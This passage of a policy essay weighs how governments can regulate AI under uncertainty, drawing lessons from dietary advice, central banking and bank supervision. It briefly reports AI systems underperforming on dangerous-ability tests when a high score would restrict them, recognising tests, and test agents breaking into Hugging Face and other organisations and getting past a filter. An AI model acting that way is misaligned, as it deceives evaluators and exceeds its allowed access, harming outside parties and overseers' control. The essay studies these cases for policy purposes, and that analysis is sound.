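*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest official review of the evidence, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It covers research published before December 2025 and treats alignment as an open scientific problem.

Developers can't write down everything they want from a system, so they train it to score well on a substitute measure. In one experiment, training on human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. In another, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead. Nobody knows whether such faults will become more dangerous as systems become more capable, or whether better training will remove them.

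It is also unclear how much laboratory tests reveal about AI systems. Some systems can now recognise when they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when told that a high score would restrict their use. This may not happen in ordinary use, but a system that behaved well only during tests would be hard to detect.

Experts disagree most widely about loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Some think this could end in human extinction. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

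In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems couldn't cause loss of control. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test would be scored. OpenAI moved to contain them, so this wasn't loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, which is a reason to be wary of relying on developers' monitoring.

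### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues, who deliberately recommend no policy, call the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma". Rules written early may prove useless or harmful and be hard to remove, while rules that wait for conclusive evidence may come too late to prevent harm. The MPC faced a similar choice over second-round effects in 2026, but it could vote again six weeks later. Major laws usually take years to pass, and AI systems improve from month to month.

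*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the right standard of proof depends on the type of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient does in food law, while process rules limit how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence. The paper lists 15 goals, including registration of the most capable systems, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

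They also think the existing evidence is biased. For example, Microsoft never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to describe dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

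This is in effect Hegsted's "why not?" applied to paperwork, and it depends just as heavily on the claim that a needless rule does almost no harm. Casper and colleagues defend that claim by pointing out that leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. That defence is weaker for smaller companies. A document written to satisfy a regulator may also give false comfort. They have a better reply to the "slippery slope" objection, arguing that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded people.

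Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote in 2024 that the risks behind "highly committal policy" should "meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues complained that the group's milestones were too vague to tell when governments had met them, and that five of its members hadn't disclosed ties to companies. In 2025 a slightly larger group, again led by Bommasani, disclosed such ties and made more definite proposals. It wants governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, track harms and protect outside researchers, and it wants policymakers to agree in advance which evidence will trigger which response. Casper's and Bommasani's groups now mostly agree on process rules, but they differ more over what to do if the evidence for a costly rule can't arrive in time.

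In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, a member of Bommasani's group, and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical about catastrophe. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They also think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to learn from.

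That objection has some force against the rule in section 1. If failing to act is 1,000 times as bad as acting needlessly, a 0.1% chance of disaster is enough to justify action, and no data can distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. But a government that declines to estimate the odds still has to decide whether to act. If it does nothing, it behaves as if the odds were below the threshold, and it has no better evidence for that than for odds above it.

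Other critics doubt that governments could write good rules even if they had the evidence. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls uncertainty the most important fact for policymakers but opposes safety standards for now, partly on the grounds that policymakers probably couldn't design them well.

### How the three fields differ

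| | Dietary advice | Monetary policy | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | weeks for blood cholesterol, decades for heart disease | hours for bond yields, one to two years for inflation | days for many faults; unknown for a fault that a system hides |
| Reversibility | new advice every five years; disease is often permanent | the rate can change within weeks; lost jobs and failed firms may not come back | a company can switch off a system it hosts but can't recall one it has published |
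| Visibility of the target | deaths are easy to count, diets hard to measure | inflation is visible; r* and the NAIRU aren't | no agreed measure of alignment |
| Worst outcome | many early deaths, spread over decades | depression or runaway inflation | disputed, up to human extinction |
| Who holds the evidence | mostly universities and governments, with some industry funding | mostly public statistical agencies and central banks | mostly the companies that the rules would cover |

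The problem in the last row limits almost everything AI policy could borrow. A critic of the Bank of England can download its data and rerun its forecasts, but outside testers of AI systems depend on access that companies grant at their own discretion, for each release and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). If a government set up a committee like the MPC without similar access to data, its members would mostly be voting based on what companies had chosen to disclose.

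### When waiting is worth it

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology. In this made-up example, there is a 90% chance that the technology is safe and yields a benefit of 8 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case allowing it at any point causes a total loss of 100.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it now | 0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 100 | 4.4 |
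| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0.9 × 8 | 7.2 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | never allow it | 0 |
| Allow it now, if the harm can be stopped at 10 | 0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 10 | 13.4 |

If the government learns nothing by waiting, allowing the technology in the second period is worth 0.9 × 8 − 10, or −2.8, so the government does better never to allow it.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an irreversible decision has an extra disadvantage, because people can't act on what they learn later. This applies even to a government that doesn't mind risk.

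The value of waiting depends on what is learned in the meantime. In the example, waiting is better than allowing the technology now only if the chance that the truth will emerge is above 61%. A pause in which nobody studies the system therefore has little value, which strengthens the case for process rules.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. People may die of a disease that the technology would have helped cure, or a less careful developer may take the lead. If the delay caused a permanent loss of 3 on top of the missed benefits, waiting would be worth 4.2, slightly less than allowing the technology at once.

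A limited release can be a good compromise. Suppose the government allows a tenth of the normal use in the first period, which brings a tenth of the benefit or the harm and reveals the truth. The value is 0.9 × 8.8 − 0.1 × 10, or about 6.9. That is nearly as good as waiting and learning the truth, and much better than waiting and learning nothing. But the calculation holds only if a small release can't do much harm. That is a reasonable assumption for bad medical advice from a chatbot, but not for a system that can copy itself or one whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download.

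### Publishing experts' disagreements

Bengio and colleagues describe both camps on loss of control but don't say how many experts belong to each. An AI panel could do better by publishing each member's estimate of the risk separately from their view of what to do, as suggested for diet in section 9. Two experts might both oppose licences for AI developers, one because she thinks disaster very unlikely and the other because she expects licences to achieve nothing. New evidence about the danger could change only the first expert's mind about licences.

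Votes on an AI panel would be less informative than votes at a central bank. Anyone can compare an MPC member's votes with inflation two years later, but a forecast of catastrophe can't be scored until it is too late to use the result. The panel could partly make up for this by also forecasting things that happen sooner, such as how well next year's systems will do on a particular test.

Grades of evidence would be harder to transfer. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference build that consensus, and it cites GRADE, the system the red-meat panel used. Studies of existing AI systems could earn respectable grades, but nearly all claims about systems that don't yet exist would get the lowest grade, because nobody can run a trial on them. Regulators who treated a low grade as a reason to do nothing would be adopting the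 drug standard that Hegsted objected to. Conflicts of interest would be at least as hard to avoid as in nutrition. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023.

### Reviews on a fixed date

The Dietary Guidelines come up for review every five years, which would be a long time in AI. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Bengio and colleagues report that this length doubled every seven months on average from 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute put it at 4.2 months in May 2026, using a stricter version of the measure, and Anthropic put it at roughly four months in June.

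If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it goes through 15 doublings between five-yearly dietary reviews, but only about a third of a doubling in the six weeks or so between rate meetings. Fifteen doublings would take a system from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 16 years of working time. If the doubling time were seven months, the system would reach tasks of about ten working weeks in the same five years.

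The measure has serious limits. Most of the tasks involve software, a 50% success rate is too low for much real work, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests. Longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, and the trend may not last five years. But even under the slower estimate, AI systems at the next review would be very different from those the rules were written for, so five years is too long between reviews whichever estimate is right.

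Some rules are already out of date in this way. Several governments decide which AI systems to regulate based on how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a system by using more computing power when it answers, which these thresholds don't count. Casper and colleagues still defend such thresholds for process rules, since a company included by mistake usually only has to do some extra paperwork.

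ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes that the government set binding safety standards on a fixed cycle. Developers would also have to tell the government confidentially how far they had automated their own research, so that reviews didn't miss a sudden advance. Combining fixed dates with triggers is sensible. It would also help to test each rule against the opposite of the problem it was designed for, as section 10 suggested for the Fed. For example, policymakers could ask what a strict licensing rule would do if progress stalled, and what a voluntary code would do if progress doubled in speed.

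### Scenarios and stress tests

Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, prepared by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They range from stagnation to faster progress driven by AI speeding up AI research. Such scenarios are more useful if they vary each assumption separately, which the Bank of England's April 2026 scenarios did not do. Adding scenarios for fast progress with good alignment and slow progress with bad alignment would show which rules depend on the pace of progress and which depend on alignment.

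If an AI panel cannot defend any probabilities for its scenarios, it should say so. Otherwise, readers may assign their own, as they did with the Bank's scenarios.

Bank regulators use scenarios in another way that may suit AI better. Each year the largest American banks have to show that they could survive a severe recession. Chris Hughes, in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need 'close supervision'"), proposes similar stress tests for AI companies. Staff would have to show that they could override or shut down a system that had taken control of something like a power grid, in a scenario they hadn't seen beforehand. Such a test can show whether the off switch works even if nobody knows how likely the scenario is. However, a capable system might recognise the drill and behave differently, which isn't a problem when regulators test a bank's loans.

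### Measures that help under rival views

People on either side of the dispute over low sodium intakes could support salt substitutes, and people who disagree about AI's risks could likewise support some AI measures. Better software security would protect hospitals from human hackers, from criminals using AI and from agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Screening orders for the materials needed to make a pathogen would help whether or not AI makes biological weapons easier to build. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists interventions that help regardless of AI's trajectory as one of the essay's four kinds of resilience.

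Rules that are easy to relax can also appeal to both sides. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests caps on how much an AI agent can spend and emergency powers to cut it off from payments. If the fears prove exaggerated, regulators can raise the caps. In terms of the two-period example, the aim is to reduce a loss of 100 to a loss of 10.

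Agreement of this kind has limits. Secure software and payment caps may be nearly all people need if AI stays manageable, but these measures might only delay a misaligned system that could outwit its overseers. As with cuts in salt, taking the first step doesn't settle whether to take the second. Governments don't always take even the easy steps. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* defends resilience against a critic who wants restrictions on what companies can release, but admits that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for it.

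### Promises to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company without a lead loses the most by pausing, so the exception covers the case in which the promise would have been hardest to keep.

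This resembles the time-inconsistency problem from section 5, but here competition matters as well as temptation. If rivals carry on, a company that pauses alone may lose customers and influence without making anyone much safer. Suppose a company would lose 10 by pausing alone and 2 if everyone paused, and the added safety from a general pause is worth 5 to it. It would sensibly agree to a general pause but refuse to pause alone. A central bank can make a credible promise by itself because it has no competitor setting a different policy rate. AI companies would need a rule that covers all of them and someone to check that they comply.

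But companies did pause in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Some of Anthropic's systems had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and the company suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable systems. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent in training that had got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

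These pauses are evidence that companies can stop despite competition. But they all followed incidents, and the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to restart. A central bank that waits until inflation is visible can still bring it down, but pausing an AI system after it had caused irreversible harm would not undo the harm. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, therefore argues for evaluations before release and circuit breakers that work before a dangerous ability reaches the public.

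Governments have also improvised restrictions on AI. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 system, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Lawfare reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. With a published threshold, the companies would have known in advance what would trigger a restriction and what would lift it.

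### A central bank for AI?

Some proposals for AI oversight closely resemble the Fed. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026), a draft by one person, describes a self-funding commission with seven members who serve 14-year terms. The Fed also funds itself, and its board has the same size and terms. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, prefers five members and thinks there is a good argument for making them independent of the president.

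Congress may not have the power to do that. Sunstein notes that the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Fed and possibly a few others. He suggests that a president could publicly promise not to dismiss the members without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator under White House control.

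Other plans give industry a role. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a body that companies fund and the federal government oversees, according to Claims Journal (2026). He compares it to FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but opposes letting them replace public oversight. The Cato Institute (2026) doubts that the arrangement would last, because the history of securities markets suggests that the division of work between the private body and the government wouldn't stay neat.

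*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the international rules on bank capital, under which banks hold larger reserves when lending grows quickly. It proposes safety requirements that tighten automatically when AI abilities surge, which would respond faster than a five-year review. But the trigger is an index of progress that, by the paper's own account, can't by itself distinguish real acceleration from companies racing each other. Central banks that targeted M1 found that an indicator can quickly stop measuring what it used to.

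The bigger problem with copying a central bank is that its independence depends on a target outsiders can check. An elected government can tell the MPC to aim for 2% inflation and see within a few years whether it has succeeded. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science for assessing the most capable AI systems. A legislature could therefore tell an AI commission to keep them "safe" but couldn't easily judge the result. The commission would have a central bank's discretion without the checkable target that makes such discretion acceptable.

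Bank supervision is a better precedent than rate-setting because it doesn't require a single number. American regulators place teams of examiners inside large banks, where they attend meetings, read internal documents and can order changes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside experts desks and nearly full access at his company, citing bank supervision as a precedent. Hughes wants a public agency to do this at every leading AI company, which would partly solve the problem of who holds the evidence.

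He also lists how bank supervision has failed. Examiners have spotted dangers and not acted, managers have reduced the work to checklists, and banks have pressured their examiners. He would move chief examiners to another company every three years, while the limit in banking is five. Rotation should make examiners less dependent on one company's goodwill, but it also removes them just as they have learned how its systems work. Even an examiner who reads every internal document learns only what the developers know, and they do not yet know enough about alignment.
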